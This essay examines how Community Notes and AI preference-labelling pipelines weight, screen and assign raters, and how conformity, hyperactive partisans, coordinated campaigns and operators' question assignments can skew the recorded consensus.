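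Suppose ten people rate two notes. Seven have a position of −0.5 and three have a position of +0.5, nobody is unusually lenient, and $\mu$ is 0.2. If we ignore the penalty and take the raters' positions as given, the best fit is as follows.

| | Helpful ratings from the seven | Helpful ratings from the three | Total | Note's position | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 7 | 0 | 7 of 10 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
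| Note B | 5 | 2 | 7 of 10 | −0.05 | 0.49 |

Both notes have the same number of supporters, but only Note B is shown. The model estimates how someone in the middle, at position 0, would rate each note. The estimate is 0.5 for Note A, halfway between 1 and 0, and 0.69 for Note B, halfway between 5/7 and 2/3. Subtracting 0.2 gives the figures in the last column.

In this example, one person on the smaller side who switches from Not Helpful to Helpful raises a note's score by 1/6, while one person on the larger side raises it by only 1/14. The platform's way of combining ratings therefore protects the smaller side quite well, but it does less to separate careful raters from careless ones. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model gives all raters equal influence on its quality estimates once it has accounted for ideology.

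### What contributors gain by matching the outcome

The pressure to conform comes from the rules about standing. Contributors have two scores. Rating Impact tracks how well their ratings match notes' eventual statuses, and Writing Impact depends on how other people rate the notes they write. According to *Auditing the Auditors*, writers lose the ability to submit notes if at least three of their last five became Not Helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) cites X's guide, whose current rules still require a Rating Impact of five before anyone can write notes.

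People with a low Rating Impact can still rate notes. Social Media Today quotes the guide as saying that everyone who joins can do so. But a separate score determines whether their ratings count in full. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an undated page of the guide, describes a second round of scoring that includes only people whose ratings matched the final status at least 66% of the time. Anyone who rated an abusive note as helpful receives a heavy deduction. The calculation uses only ratings made within 48 hours of a note's creation and before it had a status, so nobody can improve their score by copying a known result.

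These two scores treat moderate dissent differently. Suppose each match adds one point to Rating Impact and each mismatch subtracts one. A rater who matches 95% of the time gains an average of 0.9 points per scored rating and can write notes after about six ratings, while one who matches 60% of the time gains 0.2 and needs about 25. The 60% rater can make up for disagreement in Rating Impact by rating more notes, but not in the second score, because 60% is below its cutoff.

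The target here is a consensus rather than a simple majority. Note A would stay at "Needs More Ratings", so neither the seven who liked it nor the three who didn't would gain or lose points. Contributors lose points only when they disagree with a note that both sides support, or support one that the model classifies as broadly unhelpful. This is much milder than output agreement, which penalises the three every time they are outnumbered. It still gives contributors a reason to avoid divisive notes, because a rating that never gets scored can't help them reach five points.

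### Signs of conformity

*Auditing the Auditors* tests whether behaviour changed by comparing public ratings from before and after 1 October 2022, by which time the new rules had begun to take effect. The ratings run from June 2022 to May 2023. X doesn't publish raters' positions, so the researchers reconstructed them for each week by rerunning X's code on all the ratings up to that point.

| Measure | Before | After |
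|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between alignment and rating, among 1,202 continuing users | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts whose first note became Helpful, other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Squared error when predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

"Alignment" is the product of the rater's and the note's positions. The lower correlation means that a person's side and a note's side had become less useful for predicting the rating. We would expect this if people had begun to rate with the outcome in mind instead of their own side. However, the 1,202 users came from both sides, so the figure doesn't show that the minority in particular had changed how it rated.

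Among contributors who were active before October, the share on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% by the new year. Among those who joined between October and January, it barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.5%. When the researchers used a later version of X's code, the fall among earlier contributors was less than half as large, from 30.8% to 27.8%.

The table also shows that notes on all kinds of topics became more likely to succeed, but the increase was smaller for controversial topics. Over the 12 weeks on each side of the cutoff, the gap in success rates between controversial and other topics widened by 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1).

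The researchers also tracked what 1,052 people who had been active before the change chose to rate. Of these, 354 had positions on the minority side. The share of the minority's ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else's (the interval runs from 0.8 to 14.3). Minority raters seem to have shifted to less controversial notes rather than leaving, since their total number of ratings rose by roughly 14% relative to the others, although that increase could be due to chance.

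This last result is probably the best evidence of the five, because it uses positions from before the change and anything that affected both sides equally would cancel out.

### A model of strategic rating

*Auditing the Auditors* also models how the rules could produce these patterns. Each contributor has a private view of a note, $r$, and a guess about the outcome, $m$. Moving away from either one is costly, with a weight of $\rho$ on the private view and $1-\rho$ on the guess. The report that minimises the total cost is

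$$a = \rho\, r + (1-\rho)\, m$$

Suppose someone thinks a note is unhelpful ($r = 0$) but expects it to become Helpful ($m = 1$). They report 0 if $\rho$ is 1, and 0.5 (Somewhat Helpful) if $\rho$ is 0.5. A person who likes the note reports 1 in both cases, so the pressure changes only the dissenter's rating.

This can change what the public sees. If the three people who disliked Note A all report 0.5, the model's estimate for someone in the middle rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the note's helpfulness rises from 0.30 to 0.55. Note A then passes the threshold of 0.40 and appears to have support from both sides, even though nobody on the smaller side has come to like it.

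The researchers prove that if everyone reports their private view, the platform's estimates of helpfulness approach the true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people conform, the estimate for at least one note settles on the wrong value. Conformity also distorts the raters' estimated positions. On average, a person whose true position is $f$ appears at

$$\hat{f} = w f + c\,(1-w)$$

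where $w$ is an average of $\rho$ across notes that gives more weight to divisive ones, and $c$ is a shared pull towards the majority's side, which is the positive side here. Suppose $w$ is 0.8, $c$ is 0.4, and the minority makes up 40% of raters, spread evenly between −1 and 0. Somebody at −0.6 then appears at −0.4, and anyone between −0.1 and 0 appears to belong to the majority. The platform would estimate the minority at 36% of raters, so it would underestimate how many people disagree with the majority as well as how strongly they do.

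These results show what follows if people conform, but not whether they do. The model also assumes that the pull towards the expected outcome is at least as strong on controversial notes as on others. That may be wrong for Community Notes, where the most divisive notes tend to end up without a status, so nobody loses points on them. The researchers describe their smooth penalty as an approximation of the platform's actual rules, and this is one place where the difference could matter a lot.

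### Did the rule cause the change?

Twitter didn't assign the new rules at random, so the study compares two periods in which many other things changed. According to the paper, its comparison of topics is descriptive and can't identify the mechanism by itself.

The timing is a serious problem for the results about continuing users. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) quotes a Community Notes announcement from 21 December 2022 that the requirement to unlock writing, which had applied only to new contributors since September, would now apply to everybody. The study of 1,202 continuing users ends on 1 January 2023, so the requirement covered them for less than two weeks of the three months after the cutoff. The requirement covered the 1,052 people in the study of controversial notes for only the last few days.

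The researchers interpret the shift among earlier contributors as a response to a policy those contributors had experienced, but for most of the period only the newcomers had to earn the right to write notes. The earlier contributors might still have changed their behaviour because they cared about their scores or expected the rule to apply to them. The newcomers' positions did not change. They may have conformed from their first day, which would leave no change to observe, but the data can't distinguish this from no conformity at all.

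The platform also relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, which could have widened the gap between topics even if nobody changed how they rated. If the threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, Note B, at 0.49, would become Helpful, but Note A, at 0.30, would not. Lowering the threshold mostly helps notes that were just below it, and divisive notes are less likely to be that close.

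In the post that introduced the new rules, Twitter also said it would admit larger groups of applicants more often and show notes to more people in the US. Elon Musk bought the company that October, and the US midterm elections followed in November. Events like these could easily have affected the two sides differently, for instance by changing which political notes each side wanted to rate.

Growth also makes the reconstructed positions harder to interpret. The positions are relative, so new raters can shift the whole scale, including the estimates for people whose behaviour hasn't changed. The researchers also estimate them from the same ratings they use to measure conformity. When there are few ratings, each one has a large effect on its own prediction, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. This effect shrinks as ratings accumulate, which could explain some of the fall in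 the correlation from 0.79 to 0.53, and some of the rise in the model's error on the ratings it was trained on, from 0.049 to 0.106.

Conformity may not raise prediction error. If $\rho$ is 0.5 on every note, each report is an average of a private view and a guess about the outcome, and averaging usually reduces noise. Noise would increase only if the variance of people's guesses were more than three times that of their private judgments. A large number of newcomers with short rating histories seems at least as good an explanation for higher error.

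The topics were also sorted roughly. The researchers classed arguments about the footballers Messi and Ronaldo as controversial, and climate and the environment as uncontroversial. They tried three automatic methods of assigning topics, and all three assigned a note the same topic only 11% of the time. Still, controversial notes declined relative to the others under every method. They also declined when the researchers ignored topics and defined a controversial note as one with an extreme position.

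Most of the results agree, and together they make conformity plausible. But we can't tell from them how much of the change came from the new rules, and the intervals are wide enough that even the total change could be small. A better test would be to randomly assign new contributors different thresholds and check whether those who need more points rate fewer divisive notes. The company's reason for keeping the rule, according to the announcement that BGR quotes, was that it had greatly increased average note quality, but the company gave no figures.

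### A few very active raters

If a platform stopped checking its raters, though, a small and unrepresentative group could decide what everybody sees. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people between 2021 and 2025. Activity became more unequal as the programme expanded in 2022 and has stayed that way since.

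The most active raters are also the most partisan. For posts by people with a known party, the researchers checked whether each rating favoured the Democratic or the Republican side. For instance, rating a note as helpful when it calls a Democrat's post misleading counts against the Democrats. They divided raters into ten groups by activity and measured how far apart the two political camps were in each. On their scale, where anything above 2 indicates two distinct camps, the least active tenth scored 2.80 and the most active tenth 4.17. The most active tenth also leaned Republican, while raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic.

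Rerunning the scoring code without the ten most active raters caused 4,587 of the 152,565 Helpful notes, or 3%, to lose that status. Another 7,768 notes lost their Not Helpful status. Removing the 10,000 most active raters, who make up under 1% of all raters, had a much larger effect.

Some of this would happen whoever the ten people were, because they supplied a great many ratings and notes close to the threshold change status if enough ratings are removed. The researchers didn't report the effect of removing the same number of ratings at random, so it is hard to say how much comes from these people's views and how much from the number of ratings they gave. The result also doesn't mean that the ten had a bad influence, since the notes that vanished without them may have been good.

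The simulations Mohammadi and colleagues describe are a strong argument for checking raters in some way, because even a small fraction of low-quality raters prevented helpful notes from reaching the public. But agreement with the outcome isn't a very good check on the most active people, because their ratings help determine the outcome. If a note becomes Helpful partly because of one person's rating, that person also gets credit for predicting it. And if Rating Impact adds up points as in the earlier example, people who rate thousands of notes can reach five even if they match the outcome only slightly more than half the time.

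### Outcomes that change after display

Scoring people against the final outcome also requires that outcome to be settled, but it often changes. Chuai and her co-authors found that 30.2% of the notes that went on display (13,202 of 43,782) later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, and less likely if the posts were about science or the economy.

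Displaying a note seems to trigger this. The researchers counted ratings in 15-minute intervals for four hours before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings jumped by 17% for notes that stayed up and by 90% for notes that later vanished. People who usually agreed with the note's writer became more supportive and those who usually disagreed became more negative. Both changes were larger for the notes that vanished.

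The people who usually disagreed supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period, but a note needs support from both sides, so a few of them can be enough to take it down. This is a drawback of giving the smaller side more influence per person. Note B, for example, has a score of 0.49. If one of the seven people on the larger side changes their rating from Helpful to Not Helpful, the score falls to 0.42 and the note stays up. If one of the three people on the smaller side makes the same change, the score falls to 0.32 and the note disappears.

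When the researchers reran the scoring without the opponents' ratings, estimated helpfulness rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that these notes more likely disappeared because of ideological or strategic rating than because they were poor. Opponents turned clearly against notes that cited high-quality sources, which gives this conclusion some support. But removing a group's mostly negative ratings would raise a note's score whether or not the group was right. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

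Some of the rating against notes is coordinated. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached Helpful status in about three hours. The person behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 subscribers to a channel on the messaging service Telegram to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note had returned to "Needs More Ratings". The article reports at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

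The rules in *Contributor helpfulness scores* do little to discourage such campaigns. A rating made after a note has become Helpful affects the note's status as much as any other, but it normally doesn't count towards the rater's own score. People who respond to an appeal therefore don't normally put their scores at risk, while somebody who independently rated the note Not Helpful in the first three hours has a mismatch on their record for as long as it stays Helpful. If the campaign changes the note's status to Not Helpful, ratings made before the change and within the first 48 hours are compared with the new status, so campaigners who rated in time get credit for a match.

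## Two proposed replacements for weighting by agreement

On Community Notes, people whose ratings often differ from the final outcome can lose both their influence over notes and the right to write them. Two papers from 2026 propose other ways to weight ratings. Both start from the platform's model, which predicts a rating from the rater's leniency ($h_u$), the note's helpfulness ($i_n$) and how well the rater's position fits the note's ($f_u g_n$).

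### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

*Auditing the Auditors*, which presented the evidence of conformity, also proposes a replacement with two stages. The platform first fits its usual model with equal weights. For every rating it calculates the *residual*, which is the actual rating minus the predicted one, and then averages each rater's squared residuals over the $N_u$ notes they rated:

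$$v_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_n (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2$$

In the second stage, the platform fits the model again and gives each rater a weight of $1/v_u$. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting.

A rater's weight depends on how well the model predicts their ratings, not on whether they agree with the outcome. Suppose someone on the smaller side reliably dislikes notes that the larger side likes. Once the model has learned their position, its predictions might miss their ratings by only 0.1, which gives them a weight of 1/0.1², or 100. A careless rater whose ratings the predictions miss by 0.5 gets a weight of 1/0.5², or 4.

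The argument for these weights is that they make the best use of noisy judgments. If two people's errors about a note have variances of 0.01 and 0.25, a plain average of their judgments has a variance of 0.065. Inverse-variance weights reduce this to 0.0096, slightly less than the 0.01 from using the more precise person's judgment alone. *Auditing the Auditors* proves a similar result for the whole model. As the numbers of raters and notes grow, the estimates of helpfulness approach the true values, and no other set of positive weights gives them a lower variance.

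But the theorem assumes that everyone reports their private view, and the rest of the paper argues that they don't. This matters because conformity usually makes ratings less noisy. If someone moves every rating halfway towards an expected outcome that is close to the model's own estimate, the random part of their ratings halves and their average squared residual falls to a quarter. They then get four times the weight of an equally good rater who reports honestly.

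The researchers tested the method on about a year of ratings ending in June 2024. Each week, they fitted both versions to the ratings so far and predicted the following week's. The two-stage method reduced the mean absolute error by 5.7% and the median by 28%. Typical predictions improved much more than the worst ones, as we would expect if the second stage fits predictable people more closely and everyone else less closely.

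Some of the improvement may come from the second stage weakening the penalty for large values relative to the data. An average squared residual of 0.1 gives a weight of 10, so most weights are well above 1, but the penalty stays the same. This could change the predictions regardless of who got the extra weight. Better predictions of ratings also don't necessarily mean a better measure of helpfulness.

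### Weighting raters by how closely they follow quality

Goyal and colleagues add one number for each rater, which they call quality sensitivity:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + h_u + s_u i_n + f_u g_n$$

The paper's symbol for the sensitivity $s_u$ is $\rho$, but this is unrelated to the $\rho$ that measures honesty in *Auditing the Auditors*. The platform's current model is the special case in which everyone has a sensitivity of 1. Someone with a sensitivity of 0 responds to which side a note favours but not to its quality.

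To estimate sensitivity, the method removes the rater's leniency and political preference from each rating. This leaves a remainder, $d_{un} = r_{un} - \mu - h_u - f_u g_n$. The method then measures how strongly the remainders follow the notes' estimated quality:

$$s_u = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_n i_n d_{un} + \lambda}{\sum_n i_n^2 + \lambda}\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$, which is about 2 in the paper's data, pulls the estimate towards 1. New raters therefore start with normal influence and lose it only if their ratings lower the estimate.

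Suppose someone has rated 100 notes, half with an estimated quality of 0.2 and half with −0.2. The squares of the 100 estimates add up to 4. If the person's remainders (what is left of their ratings after the method removes their political preference) match the notes' quality on average, their sensitivity is (4 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 1. If they rate purely along party lines, their remainders are zero and their sensitivity is 2/6, or about 0.33. After 1,000 such notes, it would be 2/42, or about 0.05.

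The method then recalculates each note's quality, weighting each person's remainder by their sensitivity, and repeats the two steps for five rounds. This resembles Dawid and Skene's method, except that it removes the effect of political preference before estimating each person's reliability.

Goyal and colleagues applied it to 45 million ratings of notes on political posts from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Most raters' influence barely changed. The median rater had 1.01 times the normal weight, the lowest 1% had at most 0.48 times, and the highest 1% had at least 1.45 times. Inverse-variance weights can vary far more, since *Auditing the Auditors* caps them only at 10,000.

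Sensitivity seems to be a lasting trait, at least among active raters. When the researchers randomly split each person's ratings in half and estimated sensitivity from each half, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings. The new model also predicted held-out ratings slightly better than the current one, with about 2.6% lower squared error.

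The larger benefit was speed. For notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. But accuracy here means closeness to the same method's estimate a few days later, so a method that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also do well.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and ran simulations in which they knew each note's true quality. The bad raters in these simulations voted along party lines, clicked at random or always gave the same answer. The new method reduced the average squared error from 0.194 to 0.143 when 30% of raters were bad, and from 0.107 to 0.101 when none were. The simulations are good evidence that the method can find such raters, but they don't include honest people with unusual views.

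### Why partisans get high inverse-variance weights

Goyal and colleagues also considered inverse-variance weighting and rejected it. They don't discuss *Auditing the Auditors*, but they applied a similar formula to their own data and found that weights rose sharply with a rater's distance from the political centre.

The 100-note example shows why. The careful rater follows quality, with random error of variance 0.09. The partisan rates only by side, with no random error. The random clicker chooses Helpful half the time. A nurse rates like the careful rater on 80 notes but strongly disagrees with the estimated quality of 20 medical ones. Ten of these have an estimated quality of 0.2, but she has noticed unsafe advice in them, so her remainders are −0.8. The other ten have an estimated quality of −0.2, but she knows they are correct, so her remainders are 0.8.

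| Rater | Average squared residual | Inverse-variance weight (careful rater = 1) | Quality sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Partisan | 0.04 | 2.25 | 0.33 |
| Random clicker | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Nurse | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The current model is wrong about the partisan only in predicting that their ratings respond somewhat to quality. This error is 0.2 on every note, or 0.04 when squared, which is less than the careful rater's random error. If quality varied more, between 0.4 and −0.4, the partisan's squared error would be 0.16 and the careful rater would get more weight. The objection therefore depends on the data, and Goyal and colleagues' data support it.

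The rating scale probably adds to the problem. Someone who likes half of a certain kind of note is hard to predict even if they judge every note carefully. If they choose only Helpful or Not Helpful, their ratings have a variance of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for someone who likes 95% of such notes.

Inverse-variance weighting protects consistent partisans on the smaller side, which is the goal of *Auditing the Auditors*. But consistent partisans on the larger side gain just as much, and people in the middle lose. Quality sensitivity mostly avoids this. Its correlation with political intensity was −0.075, and the two sides had average sensitivities of 0.976 and 1.009.

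Sensitivity has its own weakness, because it measures how strongly ratings follow quality but not how noisy they are. If the careful rater's random error doubled, their sensitivity would still be about 1, but their inverse-variance weight would fall by three quarters.

### Disagreement that isn't about politics

Both methods treat the nurse the same as the random clicker. Goyal and colleagues criticise inverse-variance weighting for penalising people whose views don't fit on a single political axis, but their own method has much the same problem. It estimates quality from the raters, so a view that the axis doesn't explain stays in the remainder and, when most others disagree with it, counts against anyone who holds it.

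There is good evidence that such views exist on Community Notes. *Two Fault Lines* refitted the platform's model with a second axis, which reduced its error on held-out ratings by 6%. It then estimated raters' positions without using any notes about COVID or Ukraine, and used those positions to predict how the same people rated notes on the two topics. Adding the second axis reduced the error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine. Both improvements were bigger than those from the first axis.

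The researchers tentatively interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, though it may partly reflect region or language. Whatever the axis measures, much of what a one-axis model treats as noise on these topics comes from consistent differences between people.

These differences also affect which notes appear to be good. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7% of those with the most. People at one end of that axis tend to like the notes with the most disagreement, but the model gives those notes low helpfulness scores, so liking them would tend to lower a person's sensitivity under Goyal and colleagues' formula. Some of these notes may really be less helpful, in which case the lower weight would be fair.

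Goyal and colleagues reply that extra axes could fit noise, because a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of notes. Chuai and colleagues report that the platform chose a single axis for a similar reason, when it had few contributors, and expected to add axes as it grew. Goyal and colleagues also repeated their main tests with two axes and still needed 24% to 27% fewer ratings.

This is fairly strong evidence that quality sensitivity isn't just a substitute for a missing second axis, but it doesn't show who gets low weights. The high correlation between halves of a person's ratings doesn't show this either, because the nurse would disagree just as consistently in both halves. We could check this directly by testing whether people far out on the second axis regain influence when the model includes it.

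### Aggregating information or counting votes

Goyal and colleagues recognise that unequal influence raises the question of who decides which voices count more. They answer that their method aggregates information and isn't a vote, and that weighting people by demonstrated accuracy is standard practice for such methods.

This is a reasonable defence for notes about facts, such as the date of a photograph. However, the method never checks whether a note is right. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a quality estimate that comes from the raters. Ratings of helpfulness can also reflect judgments, such as whether a post needed a note.

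There is also a mathematical problem. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that ratings alone can't determine which notes are better, because somebody has to decide which political position counts as neutral. The reason is that for any number $c$,

$$i_n + f_u g_n = (i_n + c\,g_n) + (f_u - c)\,g_n$$

We can move every rater's position by the same amount, adjust the notes' helpfulness to compensate, and get identical predictions.

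Notes A and B each had seven supporters out of ten. With the neutral point halfway between the two groups of raters, A's helpfulness was 0.30 and B's was 0.49. If the neutral point moves to the larger group's position, the seven raters in that group go from −0.5 to 0 and the other three go from 0.5 to 1. A's helpfulness becomes 0.80 and B's becomes 0.51. A now scores higher than B, although every predicted rating stays the same.

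In practice, the platform's penalty on large values determines the neutral point. In a simplified version of the model, Gamba and colleagues show that the penalty places it between the true neutral position and the average rater's position. If most raters lean one way, so do the quality estimates. They conclude that the model "natively performs preference aggregation" and recovers the truth only as a special case. They confirmed the pattern in simulations but haven't yet tested it on real Community Notes ratings.

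Neither proposal avoids this problem. In Goyal and colleagues' model, the same substitution works if each rater's position moves by $c\,s_u$ instead of $c$. The theorem in *Auditing the Auditors* assumes that the average rater's position is already known, but ratings can't provide that information. Expert verdicts on a sample of notes could set the neutral point, but Gamba and colleagues point out that this makes the experts' perspective the standard.

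### Does a lone expert get credit later?

Goyal and colleagues argue that their method won't penalize experts for long. If an expert spots a flaw that most raters miss, the information should spread, later ratings should confirm the expert's view, and the expert's sensitivity should rise. This works in the example, where the nurse's sensitivity rises from 0.33 to 1.4 if the estimated quality of all 20 medical notes reverses.

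But many people may have to rate a note after learning about the flaw. Suppose 49 other raters have remainders of 0.2 for the note and the nurse's is −0.8. Even if she has full weight, another 45 raters at −0.2 would be needed just to bring the note's estimated quality down to zero. Until then, her low sensitivity also reduces her influence on every other note she rates.

The delay can also harm readers. *Auditing the Auditors* cites a finding that a note reduces reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours. The ten correct notes that the nurse supported might appear too late to help much.

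The paper doesn't test how often experts are vindicated, and it says the argument holds only if the quality estimate eventually moves towards the expert's view. That is unlikely to happen for people who disagree because of their values.

### How people might respond

Neither paper tested how people would behave under its new rule. *Auditing the Auditors* calls the effect on incentives "a separate behavioral question". Goyal and colleagues hope raters will take more care and choose subjects they know well.

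The example suggests that raters could also respond in less welcome ways. Under inverse-variance weighting, the careful rater could more than double their weight by ignoring quality and rating along party lines. Under quality sensitivity, the nurse could triple hers by rating the medical notes as everyone else does. She would again be rewarded for conforming, though now to the part of the consensus that crosses party lines.

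Goyal and colleagues also warn that a manipulator could build up a good record honestly and then use it to attack a few notes. They simulated groups of established partisan raters attacking good notes from the other side. Their method reduced the squared change in those notes' scores by 8% to 39% compared with the current model. But the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the new method, so attackers who understood it might do more damage.

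More analysis of the existing ratings won't settle these questions. Both papers tested their methods on ratings made after Twitter introduced Rating Impact, when contributors had a reason to anticipate the outcome, so a contributor's high sensitivity in these data may partly measure how well they predict the consensus.

Changing the weights would also leave raters with a reason to match outcomes as long as the right to write notes depended on doing so. *Auditing the Auditors* suggests that Rating Impact could reward predictability instead. That would remove the direct reward for matching the outcome, but it would give anyone who wants to write notes a reason to rate more like a partisan.

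## Choosing whom to ask and modelling the spread of opinion

Weights can only adjust the balance among people who have answered. Before anyone answers, an operator decides who can take part, which questions each person gets and which responses they compare. Each of these choices can remove a minority view without changing anyone's pay or weight.

### Screening contributors for agreement

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and unusually well-documented case of choosing whom to ask. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used a screening test to choose a team of about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups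 they felt able to judge, because they wanted a team sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

An agreement cutoff can work against that aim. In the earlier example, where a 30% minority differed from the majority on 40% of questions, minority members matched the majority's answers 59% of the time and majority members matched them 95% of the time. Suppose the researchers' own labels are the majority's answers, and candidates take a 20-question test with a 75% cutoff. Nearly all of the majority candidates pass but only 11% of the minority candidates do, so the minority's share falls from 30% of candidates to about 4% of the team. If the groups differ on only 20% of questions, 70% of the minority candidates pass and the minority makes up 23% of the team.

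OpenAI's screening test doesn't seem to have produced a uniform team. The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the screened contractors also predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth almost as well as those of the people they were trained on (69.6% against 72.4%). But both groups came from the same two suppliers, and none of these figures measures the views of people who failed the test or never applied.

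Other early projects screened workers differently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the supplier removed freelancers who did badly on items that several trusted labelers had agreed on, which is close to using golden questions. *DynaSent* (2020), which introduced a dataset of positive and negative sentences, removed workers who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time. This rule is much looser, but the paper still warned that it could introduce bias, since the reasons for the disagreement were unknown.

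Screening workers for agreement with researchers may not help much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that excluding workers who agreed less with the researchers did not improve the data.

Developers of major models have said little about their annotators since 2022, so current practice is hard to assess. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, by defining the target population and filling quotas for its subgroups.

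### Skipping the people who would disagree

An operator can also keep everyone on the team but avoid asking people when they are likely to dissent. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed with the data-labelling company Quality Match. The method predicts which annotators will disagree with the majority label and cancels their assignments before they start.

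The researchers tested it on street scenes for self-driving cars, with questions such as whether an object was a human being. One dataset had about a million answers from 94 annotators, with an average disagreement rate of 4%. Disagreement depended mostly on how ambiguous the image was, who the annotator was, and how tired they were. In simulations, cancelling 22% of assignments preserved over 99% of the majority labels, and cancelling 60% preserved over 96%.

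This is a sensible way to save money on questions with a right answer, such as whether something is a statue or a pedestrian, where a dissenting vote doesn't represent a minority interest. Liao and colleagues remark that their results naturally extend to other machine-learning tasks, but preferences would be a bad fit. Suppose the method perfectly predicted the votes of the ten contributors who split seven to three over X and Y. It would cancel the three votes for Y and save 30% of the cost, and the majority label would still be X. Quality as the method measures it would be unchanged, but the recorded split would go from 70/30 to 100/0.

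The method also counts "can't solve" as disagreement, so it learns not to select annotators who honestly report that a question has no clear answer.

### Steering results by choosing who judges what

Even if everyone does the same amount of work and answers honestly, the operator can influence the result by choosing who gets which question. In an example from *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), Alice and Bob can each judge one chatbot response. Alice tends to find health responses unsafe, and Bob tends to find political ones unsafe.

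Suppose Alice is sensitive to responses about health and Bob to responses about politics. Each has an 80% chance of labelling a response "unsafe" if it is on their own sensitive subject and a 20% chance if it is on the other. If Alice judges a response about politics and Bob judges one about health, the operator can expect 0.4 "unsafe" labels in total. If they swap, it can expect 1.6. A count of who took part would be the same in both cases, because each person does one task.

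The operator can't steer the total number of flags by choosing who judges what if each person is equally strict on every subject. If Alice flagged 60% of items on any subject and Bob flagged 20%, and each judged one item, the expected total would be 0.8 flags whichever item each person got. Steering depends on people's judgments varying by subject, and minorities often disagree with the majority on some subjects and not others.

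For example, suppose ten contributors judge 100 questions, and on 40 of them a minority of three disagrees with the other seven. Each question needs five judgments and each person makes 50. The operator can use all 150 of the minority's judgments on the 60 questions where everyone agrees. The minority then supplies 30% of the feedback, in proportion to its size, but has no influence on any question where its view differs.

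Liu and colleagues tested steering by replaying existing judgments. In one dataset, 104 people had rated the safety of the same chatbot conversations. A simulated operator looked at each person's ratings of 100 conversations, then chose three from another 104 for that person to judge. Every conversation got three judges with a fixed gender mix. The researchers trained a language model on the selected judgments and had it assess new conversations.

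The effect varied widely. With one division of the conversations, the model flagged 16% of new ones as unsafe when the assignments ignored past answers and 72% when the operator tried to raise the number. With another division, the figures were 0% and 5%. In two designs using a larger version of the dataset, steering raised the flag rate by about nine percentage points in the first and six in the second, though the second increase could have been due to chance. In the second design, models trained on different neutral assignments differed from one another on 13% of decisions, so the choice of who judges which conversations can affect the model even when nobody is trying to steer it.

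The researchers could study the mechanism better with a dataset in which 48 people rated hazards in driving videos. They trained one model on assignments meant to raise the ratings and another on assignments meant to lower them. The table shows the difference between the two models' average ratings on a 100-point scale.

| What the operator knew or could do | Gap between the two models |
|---|---|
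| 288 past ratings per person | 7.0 |
| 64 past ratings per person | 4.9 |
| 16 past ratings per person | 2.3 |
| 288 past ratings, shuffled among videos | −0.2 |
| 288 past ratings, each person's mix of content fixed | 5.0 |
| 288 past ratings, half of assignments fixed by a neutral rule | 2.8 |

Shuffling kept each person's tendency to rate high or low but removed the link to particular kinds of video, and the gap disappeared. This fits the example of Alice and Bob. With only 16 past ratings, the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish the effect from the result of giving the operator somebody else's history. An operator therefore needs to know quite a lot about each person, which is more realistic for a company that employs the same annotators for months than for one that recruits strangers for an afternoon.

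Fixing half the assignments in advance cut the gap by more than half without reducing anyone's work. Fixing the mix of content each person saw helped less with the videos and didn't clearly help with the chatbot conversations.

The paper also proves that steering can reverse a majority. It constructs a population of 27 people and three options, where each pair of options splits the population 15 to 12. Each person makes one comparison, and each pair gets nine judgments. An operator who knows everyone's ranking can make the recorded result for each pair either 7 to 2 for the more popular option or 6 to 3 against it, in any combination. Real populations may be harder to steer, but the example shows that equal workloads don't guarantee that the recorded majority matches the real one. The researchers recommend that audits record how the operator assigned questions and what it knew about people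 at the time.

### Asking where the guesses are worst

Predictions about people's answers can also help an operator find views it would otherwise miss. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses an AI model to guess each person's preferences from a profile and can replace only some of the guesses with real answers. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, is for choosing which guesses to replace.

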